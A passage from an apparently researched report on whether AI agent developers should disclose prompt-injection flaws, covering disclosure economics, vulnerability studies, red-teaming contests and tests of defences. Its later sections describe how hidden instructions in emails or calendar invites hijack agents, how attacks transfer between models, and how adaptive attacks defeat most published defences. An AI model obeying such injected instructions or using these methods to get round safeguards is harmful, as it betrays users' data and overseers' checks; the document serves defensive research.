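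Some rivals may be unable to make the repair, perhaps because they depend on a downloaded model that they cannot retrain. In that case, publication mainly makes an attack come sooner. The probability that attackers would know the flaw within three months is 26% if it is kept secret and 95% if it is published with b = 1. A public warning could still help if it persuaded customers to disconnect the agent from their email.

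The result can reverse when users are slow to update. Suppose each rival's customers install a repair two months after its release, on average. With b = 1, attackers reach a given customer before the update 44% of the time under silence and 73% of the time after publication. Publication would be better only if b were below about 0.33. But a clear notice might make people update faster. If it reduced the average delay to about a week, the 73% would fall to 36%, and publication would again be better.

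If a defence, such as a filter, works only while attackers do not know its rules, publishing them destroys the developer's own protection and gives rivals nothing of lasting value. The developer can still announce that the flaw existed, and when, without revealing the rules. It could also share them privately, but each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If six companies held the secret and each had a 2% chance of leaking it in any month, the secret would have about an even chance of lasting six months. Such a defence can give developers time to build a better one, and companies that share it should plan to replace it.

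### Who pays for finding the flaw

Sharing also saves work. Suppose finding the flaw takes three person-months and fitting a repair to a particular agent takes one. If all six companies work separately, they spend 24 person-months. If one finds the flaw and tells the others, they spend three finding it and six fitting the repairs, or nine in total. However, the finder does all the searching, which saves each rival three person-months.

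*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security to minimise the sum of that spending and their expected loss from a breach. When a firm shares security information, part of its spending also protects the other firm.

In the simplest version, a dollar of shared protection replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million if they worked alone, and half of each firm's work also benefits the other when they share. Each then spends about $6.7 million and receives $3.3 million worth of protection from the other, so both are as secure as before at two-thirds of the cost.

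In more general versions of the model, sharing can make firms more or less secure. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own security spending so much that its risk of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more money than it expects to lose. A developer that saves three person-months could use them to look for other flaws, but it might also reduce its security team.

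If each firm can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome in the model is that neither shares anything. A firm gains nothing from protecting its partner, and the partner responds to the help by spending less, which leaves it with less to share in return. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of a sharing group for the others' losses, minus the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. The group would have to measure those losses, which would be difficult when an agent's users do not know that an attack occurred.

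*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by including customers. In its model, buyers have more confidence in a firm that cooperates with its competitors on security, so sharing can increase demand. Sharing can also soften price competition, which helps the firms but may not help buyers. When one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing and investing more. Larger firms and firms whose products are close substitutes have more reason to share.

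Sharing can also harm firms in this model, because a leak about a breach can drive customers away. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the benefits of sharing outweigh this harm at first, but that the harm outweighs the benefits when firms share everything. Partial sharing follows from those assumptions, so the model is not independent evidence that real firms will share. If cooperation reduced demand, firms in the model would share nothing.

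The leading AI companies are large and sell similar products, so Gal-Or and Ghose's model predicts that they should want to share security information. Longpre and colleagues reported a lack of evidence that they do, which fits the model of Gordon and colleagues better, although informal exchanges could have gone unnoticed. The main benefit of sharing in Gal-Or and Ghose's model depends on business customers choosing an agent partly because its maker cooperates with rivals, and it is unclear whether they do.

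### The quantities that evidence would have to supply

The worked example shows which measurements would do most to settle the matter:

- **How quickly attackers and rivals find the same flaw without help (a and d).** Records of rediscovery could supply estimates, especially if several developers compared the dates on which they found a shared flaw.
- **How quickly attackers use a publication (b).** For ordinary software, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure speeds up the spread of attacks. The rate for agents could differ, and it probably depends on whether the developer releases the attack text.
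- **How quickly rivals and their users are protected (p).** This includes the time people take to install an update, as well as the time a company takes to write one.
- **How much of the attack survives the fix, and how much survives once attackers know the fix.** Tests with adaptive attacks can measure both.
- **How many companies have the flaw, how many of them a private group would reach, and how often such groups leak.**

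The rate at which attackers find flaws unaided is probably the hardest to measure, because successful attackers have no reason to announce what they know. After fixing a flaw, a developer could search its old logs for earlier attempts to exploit it. Even a rough count from several companies would be better than the guess of 0.1 a month used here, but the companies would need to have kept their logs and be willing to share the results.

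## Measured effects of publishing software vulnerabilities

Researchers have estimated how much disclosure speeds up repairs to ordinary software, how attacks change once a flaw is public, and how often two people find the same flaw independently. Most of their data is from before 2012. None of these studies was a controlled experiment. Suppliers and researchers chose which flaws to publish and when, so the published flaws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected attacks and repairs.

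### Whether publication speeds up repairs

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a public database of flaws. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. In the final version, published in 2010, they gave essentially the same estimate, that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch.

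Suppliers also responded more slowly to flaws CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with suppliers and gave them useful analysis. If so, a competent intermediary may speed up repairs too.

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, raises doubts about the size of the effect, and perhaps its direction. It uses data from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers released. In the raw figures, suppliers took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. The blogger's explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and suppliers patch those first, so a simple comparison makes public disclosure look worse than it is.

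The blogger then adjusted for severity, year and type of supplier, and concluded that patches took 35% longer after private disclosure, or 63% longer in a later version of the model. But the blogger appears to have read the result backwards. The model estimates the chance that a supplier releases a patch on a given day, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the average effect of private disclosure was positive. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source suppliers were also positive, which makes sense only on this reading, since the original study found faster patches for both. The model also explained little of the variation in patching times. The 29-day gain depends heavily on how researchers adjust for the choice of which flaws to publish, but the blogger's analysis does not refute the original study.

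Publishing a working attack may put no further pressure on companies. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 473 exploited flaws. When someone released attack code before a patch existed, criminals got a head start, but companies did not treat the problem as more urgent.

These studies measured pressure on the supplier of the flawed product. That pressure is unnecessary once a developer has silently fixed its agent. Publication could then speed up repairs only by rivals with the same weakness, an effect neither study examined. Pressure also achieves less against prompt injection, which nobody knows how to eliminate completely, than against a flaw such as a broken permission check, which a supplier can correct a month sooner.

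### Attacks on secret, published and patched flaws

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) measured attacks using honeypots, computers that serve only to attract attackers, so the researchers did not have to rely on victims to notice and report attacks. Fourteen honeypots recorded traffic in nine periods of up to a week between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers compared this traffic with known patterns of attack on 328 randomly chosen flaws. Looking back, they classified each flaw in each period as secret, published without a patch, or patched.

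The honeypots recorded attackers using a flaw in 37 of the 214 cases in which it was still secret (17%), compared with 8% of cases for published flaws without a patch and 3% for patched ones. Many of the patched flaws were several years old, and attackers may have lost interest in them, so these figures do not show that secrecy attracts attacks.

The researchers also looked at changes over time to separate the effect of disclosure from such differences. The table shows the estimated change in attacks per computer per day.

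| Analysis | Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | Patching a published flaw | Patching a secret flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison between periods, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| The same comparison with its arithmetic corrected | +0.27 | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| Regression that allows for fixed differences between flaws | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |

The printed comparison contains a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, but the calculation treats this as a rise. Correcting this and some smaller errors removes the apparent benefit of patching a published flaw. The corrected figures could still easily be due to chance, because they depend mostly on the first period, when attacks on secret flaws averaged 2.38 a day with a standard error of 2.22.

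The regression is more reliable, and it suggests that publishing flaws and releasing patches both attract some extra attacks. A more elaborate model, which accounts for the time since each event, instead estimates that patching a published flaw prevents about 31 attacks a day. That is hard to believe, because published flaws attracted only 0.45 attacks a day on average.

Honeypots also miss attackers who choose their victims. Someone who wanted a particular company's tax documents would email that company's agent and never connect to a honeypot. The study is therefore more informative about indiscriminate attacks, such as hidden instructions posted on many web pages, than about targeted ones.

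### Attacks that begin before publication

Targeted attacks are easier to find in records from computers that people use. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public, using the security company Symantec's history of programs downloaded on 11 million of its customers' computers. They took malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws and checked when each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw was publicly announced, they concluded that attackers had been using the flaw in secret.

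"Before We Knew It", a study of records from 11 million computers, identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were published. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to zero-day attacks. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before publication, and the longest had lasted 30 months. Some probably lasted longer than measured, because the records started only in February 2008. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

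The average is close to the ten months that attackers needed to find a secret flaw in the worked example, but it measures how long attackers used a flaw before the public learned of it. It also does not measure what share of secret flaws attackers find, because the researchers could detect only flaws that attackers had used and someone later published. For agent developers, the main lesson is that several months without complaints are weak evidence that nobody is exploiting a flaw. A developer would have to search its logs to find out.

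Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on the flaws they studied increased by between 2 and 100,000 times after publication. The larger figure is probably an exaggeration, because they counted downloads of malicious files before publication and antivirus detections afterwards. The number of distinct malicious files also rose, by between 183 and 85,000 times. Some of these were probably repackaged copies of the same attack, although the researchers doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase.

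Even so, the pattern is plausible. Before publication, a few attackers used most of these flaws against a small number of victims. Afterwards, many attackers used them against anyone who had not updated. The developer of a hosted agent can repair every user's copy before publishing the flaw, which removes most of the second group of victims, but it cannot repair the copies of people who use a rival's agent with the same flaw.

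### Publishing at once or telling the supplier first

*Before We Knew It* compares the same flaws before and after publication. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws disclosed to everyone immediately with flaws that went through limited disclosure, in which the finder first tells the supplier or security companies. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), an article for the LSE Business Review, Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, who wrote the second study, say they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007.

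Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more firms, but the total number of attacks stayed about the same because they also ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that defenders acted faster too, since attackers abandon an attack when it stops working. This inference is reasonable, but the alerts recorded only attacks, so they can't confirm that defenders made repairs sooner.

The number of firms attacked may matter more than the number of attacks. If an agent holds access keys, one successful attack is enough to steal them, and a later drop in attacks would not help the victim. Harm could therefore increase even if the total number of attacks stayed the same, if those attacks were spread across more firms.

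Even under limited disclosure, the flaws in this study were eventually published. The results help a finder decide how long to wait before publishing, but they do not cover cases where a supplier fixes a flaw and never announces it.

### What a patch reveals

Even if a supplier leaves a security fix out of its release notes, anyone with the old and new versions of the software can compare them and see which parts changed. An attacker then has to search only those parts for the flaw. Finding it is harder when an update contains hundreds of unrelated changes and easier when the code is public, as it was for Claude Code's sandbox library.

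Arora and colleagues conclude from the honeypot data that patches give attackers new information. When a flaw was published with a patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days without one. However, the comparison covers few attacked flaws, and flaws with immediate patches may have been in more popular products, which attackers would have targeted sooner anyway. Bilge and Dumitras also note that attackers sometimes build new attacks from a patch.

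A silent fix for installed software can help attackers more than users. Skilled attackers can work out the flaw from the update, while users who read the release notes see no reason to install it quickly. Many firms take months to install updates that fix severe flaws, so attackers may have plenty of time. A clear notice would tell some attackers where to look, but those who compare the old and new versions would already know.

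Silent fixes to a hosted agent leak much less, because outsiders have neither version of the code. An attacker might notice that an attack has stopped working, but only if they already had that attack. The protection is weaker if the product also has a part that users install, or if the developer uses the same library in public code.

A downloadable model that its developer has retrained probably falls in between. Anyone can obtain both versions, but retraining can slightly change a very large number of weights, and those changes do not point to a particular attack the way an altered line of code does. Outsiders could still try many attacks on both versions and compare the results.

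### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is more useful when other people are unlikely to find it, and two 2017 studies give quite different estimates of that likelihood. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined a private collection of unpublished flaws and the attacks built on them, and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including web browsers and Android, and estimated that at least two parties independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

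Part of the difference comes from the kinds of flaws studied. The owners of RAND's collection kept flaws because they were useful for attacks, and a flaw that others find easily soon stops being useful. The flaws in *Taking Stock* were in popular software that many researchers were searching at the same time, often for bounties.

The studies also counted rediscoveries differently. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as rediscovered when it became publicly known. Herr and colleagues used suppliers' records, which can show that two people reported the same flaw. Neither method counts people, such as criminals, who find a flaw and tell nobody, so both rates are probably too low.

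Both rates are still far below the one in the worked example, where attackers alone would find about 70% of secret flaws within a year. At 20% a year, even if everyone who rediscovered a flaw were an attacker, attackers would have found roughly one in five secret flaws after a year and half after three years. In the example, the slower attackers reached one in five rivals before those rivals had repaired the published flaw. At these older rates, a year of silence would therefore be no more dangerous for rivals than publication, but the danger would keep growing until they repaired the flaw.

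When the rate of rediscovery is low, fewer rivals duplicate the search in any given year, but the others stay vulnerable for longer because they have not found the flaw.

Rediscovery may be more common for agents because many of them use the same few models and similar tools, and anyone can try a prompt injection in plain language. Guan found one weakness in three companies' coding agents, and he reported Claude Code's approved-list flaw within days of Anthropic's own repair. Researchers are more likely to write about such coincidences than about flaws that nobody else found, so these cases do not show how often rediscovery happens. The rate also depends on what counts as the same flaw, which is unclear. If two attackers use differently worded emails to exploit the same missing limit on recipients, a developer might record one flaw or two.

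### More reports and more duplicates in 2026

AI has probably made rediscovery more common since 2017, because many people can now search the same code with similar models. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, participants complained of more duplicate findings. Ken Williams of Broadcom said that organisations sometimes find a flaw internally and then receive the same finding from an outsider months later. A developer can keep such a flaw secret only for those few months.

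Cybersecurity Dive (2026) points out, however, that AI models do not always find the same flaws in the same code, because their output varies. Repeated searches could still produce many duplicates. Nobody at the forum gave a rate that could replace the 2017 estimates.

The number of reports has grown. Some forum participants described at least tenfold increases, although a minority had seen no meaningful change. GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers by August, which one of its staff believed was already an annual record for any CNA. CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time.

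The forum responses were opinions from people who chose to attend, many of whom evaluate reports for a living and so would feel any increase most. The annual total of CVE records, which provides a check on those opinions, had roughly doubled from its 2025 level by mid-November 2026, much less than a tenfold rise. A gap is expected because people have to review a report before it becomes a record, and many reports are duplicates or mistakes. According to GitHub's Madison Ficorilli, AI-generated reports were often inaccurate in the first four months of the year but have since become mostly valid.

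The increase is relevant to Eric Rescorla's argument that removing one flaw hardly improves software if flaws are plentiful. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, he could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. The 2026 findings suggest that very many flaws remained after decades of searching, but they do not show that the supply is endless. AI might eventually find flaws faster than programmers add them.

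### Faster attacks and slower repairs

Forum participants also reported that AI has made it faster to develop attacks, but they did not measure by how much. Earlier studies provide only rough baselines. Bilge and Dumitras examined flaws that were disclosed between 2008 and 2011 and later exploited, and found that attackers used 42% of them within 30 days of disclosure. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that attackers targeted a 2022 flaw in a Fortinet product within six days of the release of attack code. These figures are measured from different events, so they do not form a trend, but attackers may no longer need the 16 or 40 days they took in 2003.

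Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence told the forum that the number of disclosed flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use. Publishing a flaw therefore does not guarantee that anyone will exploit it. Attackers could still use an agent flaw that gives access to many people's email, because it would be both valuable and easy to exploit.

AI also speeds up repairs for some defenders. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. A company that updates its software continuously can deploy such fixes quickly. Many other participants said they could not repair flaws as fast as reports arrived, and volunteers who maintain open-source software are under particular pressure.

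These changes weaken the case for long silence, because someone else is more likely to find the flaw, and for publishing full details immediately, because attackers can use them sooner. They favour privately warning the companies that can repair the flaw, then telling the public soon afterwards. The private period has to be short enough to end before someone else finds the flaw, but long enough for slower companies to act.

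Security staff also have limited attention for public notices. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure affected the spread of attacks more when people reported more flaws, possibly because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff. If that still holds, the large number of reports in 2026 makes detailed disclosure riskier than the average result from 2006 and 2007 suggests. Lindsey Cerkovnik, then at CISA, told security leaders in August that they would have to argue for never patching some flaws. A notice about an agent is therefore more useful if it states clearly who has to act and what they should check.

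### Fixes that leave part of the flaw

The software studies apply most directly to programming errors in an agent's harness. A flawed sandbox on a programmer's laptop, for example, is ordinary installed software. Attackers can compare its versions, users take time to update, and the corrected version removes the flaw.

The studies are a weaker guide to prompt injection. Ransbotham and Mitra's finding that attacks end sooner after full disclosure probably depends on defences that make the attack useless. If a fix only partly works, attackers may respond by sending more emails, so publishing the attack text could increase the total number of attacks instead of only making them happen earlier. Limiting how many messages an attacker can send would reduce that danger.

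"Publication" in these studies can also mean anything from a short warning to working attack code. An increase in attacks after detailed disclosure does not show that a notice giving only the dates of exposure would also increase attacks. None of the studies tested such a notice separately, although of the notices an agent developer could publish, it would help attackers least.

The data also come from honeypots, customers' computers and firms' own networks. The developer of a hosted agent may be the only party with records of attacks on it. The developer could compare attack attempts before and after an announcement, and compare announcements that included attack text with those that did not. Outside researchers could repeat the analysis only if the developer shared its records.

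## Experiments on shared weaknesses and on defences that attackers know

Sharing a fix helps other developers only if their agents have the same weakness, and hiding it protects users only if attackers could use the details to get around the fix. Researchers have tested both conditions on AI agents. In public competitions, hundreds of people attacked many models in the same settings, and the organisers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Researchers have also retested defences that had looked nearly perfect, using attacks adjusted to each defence.

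### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent simulated tools and a policy to follow, and participants tried to make it break the policy, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 of these (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke policy repeatedly.

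Many of these attacks differ from the one on the email agent because participants could also attack as the agent's own user. Attacks hidden in outside material had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap is large, but the researchers must have calculated these averages on something other than all attempts, because the success rate across all attempts was about 3.4%, lower than either average.

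A second contest, in late 2025, covered only attacks hidden in outside material. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

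In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. The 8,648 successes therefore show that a user can read an agent's answer carefully and still miss an attack. The user would probably learn of the attack only if the developer announced it.

The contest favoured the attackers. They could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any filters they normally ran with their models. The rates are therefore an upper limit on how often a single message could succeed against these models, and they are weak evidence of how often attacks on finished products succeed.

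### Attacks that work on more than one model

After the first contest, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke them in close to 100%. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, so a company could be vulnerable to an attack that nobody had tried on its model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contest, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer to other models.

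Dziemian and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,679 successful attacks and 15 models. The table shows how the results depended on where an attack came from.

| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% | At least 50% when repeated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% | More than 10% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | More than 10% on each, except Opus | 1–5% |
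| Qwen3 VL 235B | 1% on Sonnet, 25–64% on more vulnerable models | 0% |

A model's output varies, so an attack that worked once may fail when repeated on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, repeated attacks worked at least half the time. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 therefore worked about as often on other companies' models as many attacks do when repeated on the model they were written for. Only 44 attacks beat Claude Opus 4.5, so each rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. Participants could also reuse on one model what had worked on another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than if people had developed them separately.

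Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with almost no changes. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single warning about that wording could have helped the developers of all nine models.

These results support the main assumption behind sharing, but they also suggest why companies might not share. The developer of the most resistant model has the most useful attacks to share and gets the least in return, because attacks that work on weaker models rarely work on its model. A closed group that expects its members to contribute equally could struggle to keep that developer.

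The most useful attacks are also the most dangerous to publish. If the developer of Claude Opus 4.5 had published the 44 attacks, it would have given attackers working attacks on every other model in the test.

Both contests placed different models in the same simulated agents, so they tested whether models share weaknesses. Real agents also differ in their harnesses, and a harness that limited recipients would stop some of these attacks whatever the model did. The best evidence about finished products is still Guan's report on three companies' coding agents, which is a single case. New contests and bounties may provide better evidence. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company relaunched its contests in October with $300,000 in prizes. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection,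 several companies are also sponsoring a three-week bounty for attacks on production harnesses.

### Who receives the attacks

The second contest produced thousands of working attacks. Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on that company's own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It gave all the attacks to the British and American government AI institutes, and released the testing software to the public without most of the attack texts.

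Under this arrangement, OpenAI would not automatically receive the 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, although at least 44% of them worked on each OpenAI model in the test. Gray Swan offers to run the full set of attacks on request, so a company can find out how vulnerable its model is. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the American institute CAISI, describes plans to use the data to improve the institute's security tests and to advise on future contests. An institute that holds the attacks on every company's models could also warn other companies about them, if its agreements with the companies allowed it.

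Gray Swan published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after checking that they did not work on any of the closed models. That protects the companies that sponsored the contest better than it protects people who run Qwen. Attacks on Qwen often worked on other weak models too.

In the 2025 contest, Gray Swan withheld the names of seven models at their makers' request, so a business choosing an agent could not tell which products the results for those models described. Several models in the contest were unreleased, which may explain some of these requests.

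### Twelve defences that failed

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of them against prompt injection and the rest against jailbreaks. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attacker with little computing power.

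Nasr and colleagues instead used programs that proposed an attack, observed how the defended model responded, and used the response to improve the next attempt. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences:

- Two defences that change the wording or layout of the prompt allowed as few as 1% of the fixed attacks to succeed, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.
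- A model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of the four classifiers allowed more than 90% of adaptive attacks to succeed, and the fourth allowed 71%.

The programs did not need many attempts. On a standard set of simulated office tasks, the median number of attempts before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. These medians exclude tasks on which the program never succeeded.

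OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better than the other models, but testing it only with fixed attacks would still have misled its developer. None of the fixed attacks worked on it, even without an added defence, while the adaptive program succeeded in 75% of tasks.

Nasr and colleagues chose which defences to test, so the results do not show what share of all defences would fail. They also gave their attack programs far more computing power and feedback than many criminals would have. But they were testing whether the defences worked at all, and a developer that advertises a near-zero success rate for attacks is making a claim about determined attackers too.

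### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its own model. In one experiment, the researchers used a malicious calendar invitation to try to make Gemini 2.0 reveal the user's passport number. They first developed attacks on the undefended model and tried them against eight defences, then developed new attacks with each defence in place. The table gives the highest success rate among three attack programs.

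| Defence | Attacks developed without the defence | Attacks developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers throughout outside text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Rewording of outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Filter for unnatural text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model reviews its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that compares the response with the outside text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
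| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier that compares the response with the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

For two defences, the new attacks did worse than the old ones. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the attack programs poor feedback but were not secure. A real attacker could use the older attacks, so the higher of the two figures is the better guide. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a different defence, describes a similar problem. The attack program made no progress against most versions of the defence, but the researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness.

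The last two defences in the table held up well. The better one shows a separate model the user's request and the agent's response but hides the outside text, so an attacker cannot address that model directly. Shi and colleagues say that both defences probably suit this simple test and may do worse when an attack takes several steps. The warning given to the agent also tells it not to reveal private information, which would be a nuisance to a user who wanted it to send a passport number to an airline.

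Google then retrained the model on attacks that its programs had found. Attacks developed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model, but only 18% of the time against the retrained Gemini 2.5. When the researchers developed new attacks for Gemini 2.5, however, the best one in the calendar test succeeded 94.6% of the time. They write that without testing these new attacks, they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

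A developer that published only the fall from 92% to 18% would mislead readers, even though the figures are accurate. The retraining still reduced the success rate of newly developed attacks by an average of 47 percentage points across six comparisons, although much of that came from one type of attack that almost stopped working. When the researchers combined the retraining with the warning, the best attack in the calendar test succeeded 6.2% of the time.

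### What a rival could learn from a shared attack

Google's results partly counter Michael Bargury's doubt that individual attacks teach defenders much. The retrained model resisted old attacks even when they used tools absent from its training, so it had learned more than a list of phrases. It was much less resistant to new attacks. A rival that trained its model on a shared collection of attacks could likewise expect good protection against attackers who copy known attacks and weaker protection against those who develop their own.

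The collection also has to be varied. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also finds that training on attacks works poorly when the examples miss some of the strategies attackers use. Developers therefore have a reason to pool their collections, which together would probably cover more strategies than one developer's. But a rival might benefit more from testing its agent on shared attacks than from training it on all of them.

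### How much secrecy slows attackers

Most of these experiments compare attackers who can practise against a defence with attackers who cannot. This differs from comparing attackers who have read about the defence with those who have not, because an attacker can practise without knowing how the defence works, by sending messages to an agent and watching what it does.

One of Nasr and colleagues' experiments separates the effect of shared weaknesses from the effect of attackers knowing the defence. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, MELON treats the action as coming from the outside text. An attack program given no information about MELON still succeeded in 76% of tasks on one model. When the researchers gave the program full details of the design, it succeeded in 95%.

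Secrecy therefore protected about a fifth of the tasks, and the attacker could complete most of the others without inside information. The exact difference is uncertain because it comes from one defence on one model, and the program's results varied a good deal between runs. A defence that relied less on a hidden test might weaken less if attackers learned about it.

Human attackers also succeeded without inside information. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and did not tell them which defences, if any, they faced. In the 29 combinations of task, model and defence tried by both the contestants and the researchers' attack program, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded in 69%. However, the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which helped them learn from their failures.

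Defences that eventually fail can still make attackers work harder. In the human contest, MELON reduced the success rate per attempt on one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%. Other defences had inconsistent results, and attacks on some models succeeded more often with a defence than without one. Each defence was used in only one task, so these differences may be due as much to the contestants as to the defence.

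Later work suggests that developers have more to gain by hiding an agent's reasoning and limiting how much attackers can practise. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tested recent models against automated attackers. The most resistant, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 attempts and 66% when it had the full budget. Attackers also did better when they could see the model's reasoning, which supports OpenAI's belief that hiding its agent's reasoning from outsiders gives it an advantage.

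A limit on attempts is harder to enforce outside a laboratory. Someone who wants to attack a stranger's email agent can open an account with the same service and practise on their own inbox, where they can see every result. The developer could look for accounts that receive hundreds of slightly different malicious messages, but this would not detect someone practising on a downloaded copy of the model.

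### Later tests and the defences that held

Other researchers have found the same pattern, though not always as strongly. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a test by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight published defences. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks*, the average attack success rate across several defences on a small model rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second small model, the increase was 11.5 percentage points. That is a much smaller effect than Nasr and colleagues found, perhaps because the attackers were weaker.

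*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, using more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

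If those attacks were independent, the true failure rate would probably be below 0.02%. But the researchers had planted the secrets themselves, and a program can recognise a known password far more easily than all the private information in a person's tax documents. The check also covers only the agent's text output, so an agent that can send mail or delete files needs similar checks on its actions.

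### Designs that limit a misled agent

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts checks of this kind around an agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains how CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions step by step.

Suppose the user of the email agent asks it to find the accountant's latest message and send the tax documents to the address given there. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. The interpreter fetches the message and gives it to the second model, which extracts the address but cannot use any tools. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Before the agent sends anything, a policy checks the labels on the address and the documents and either allows or blocks the action.

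A stranger's message can still mislead the second model, but it cannot add a step to a program the first model has already written. It might cause the second model to return the wrong address, so the policy also has to check where the address came from. If the policy blocks sending private documents to an address taken from an unverified message, the attack fails even when the stranger knows the policy.

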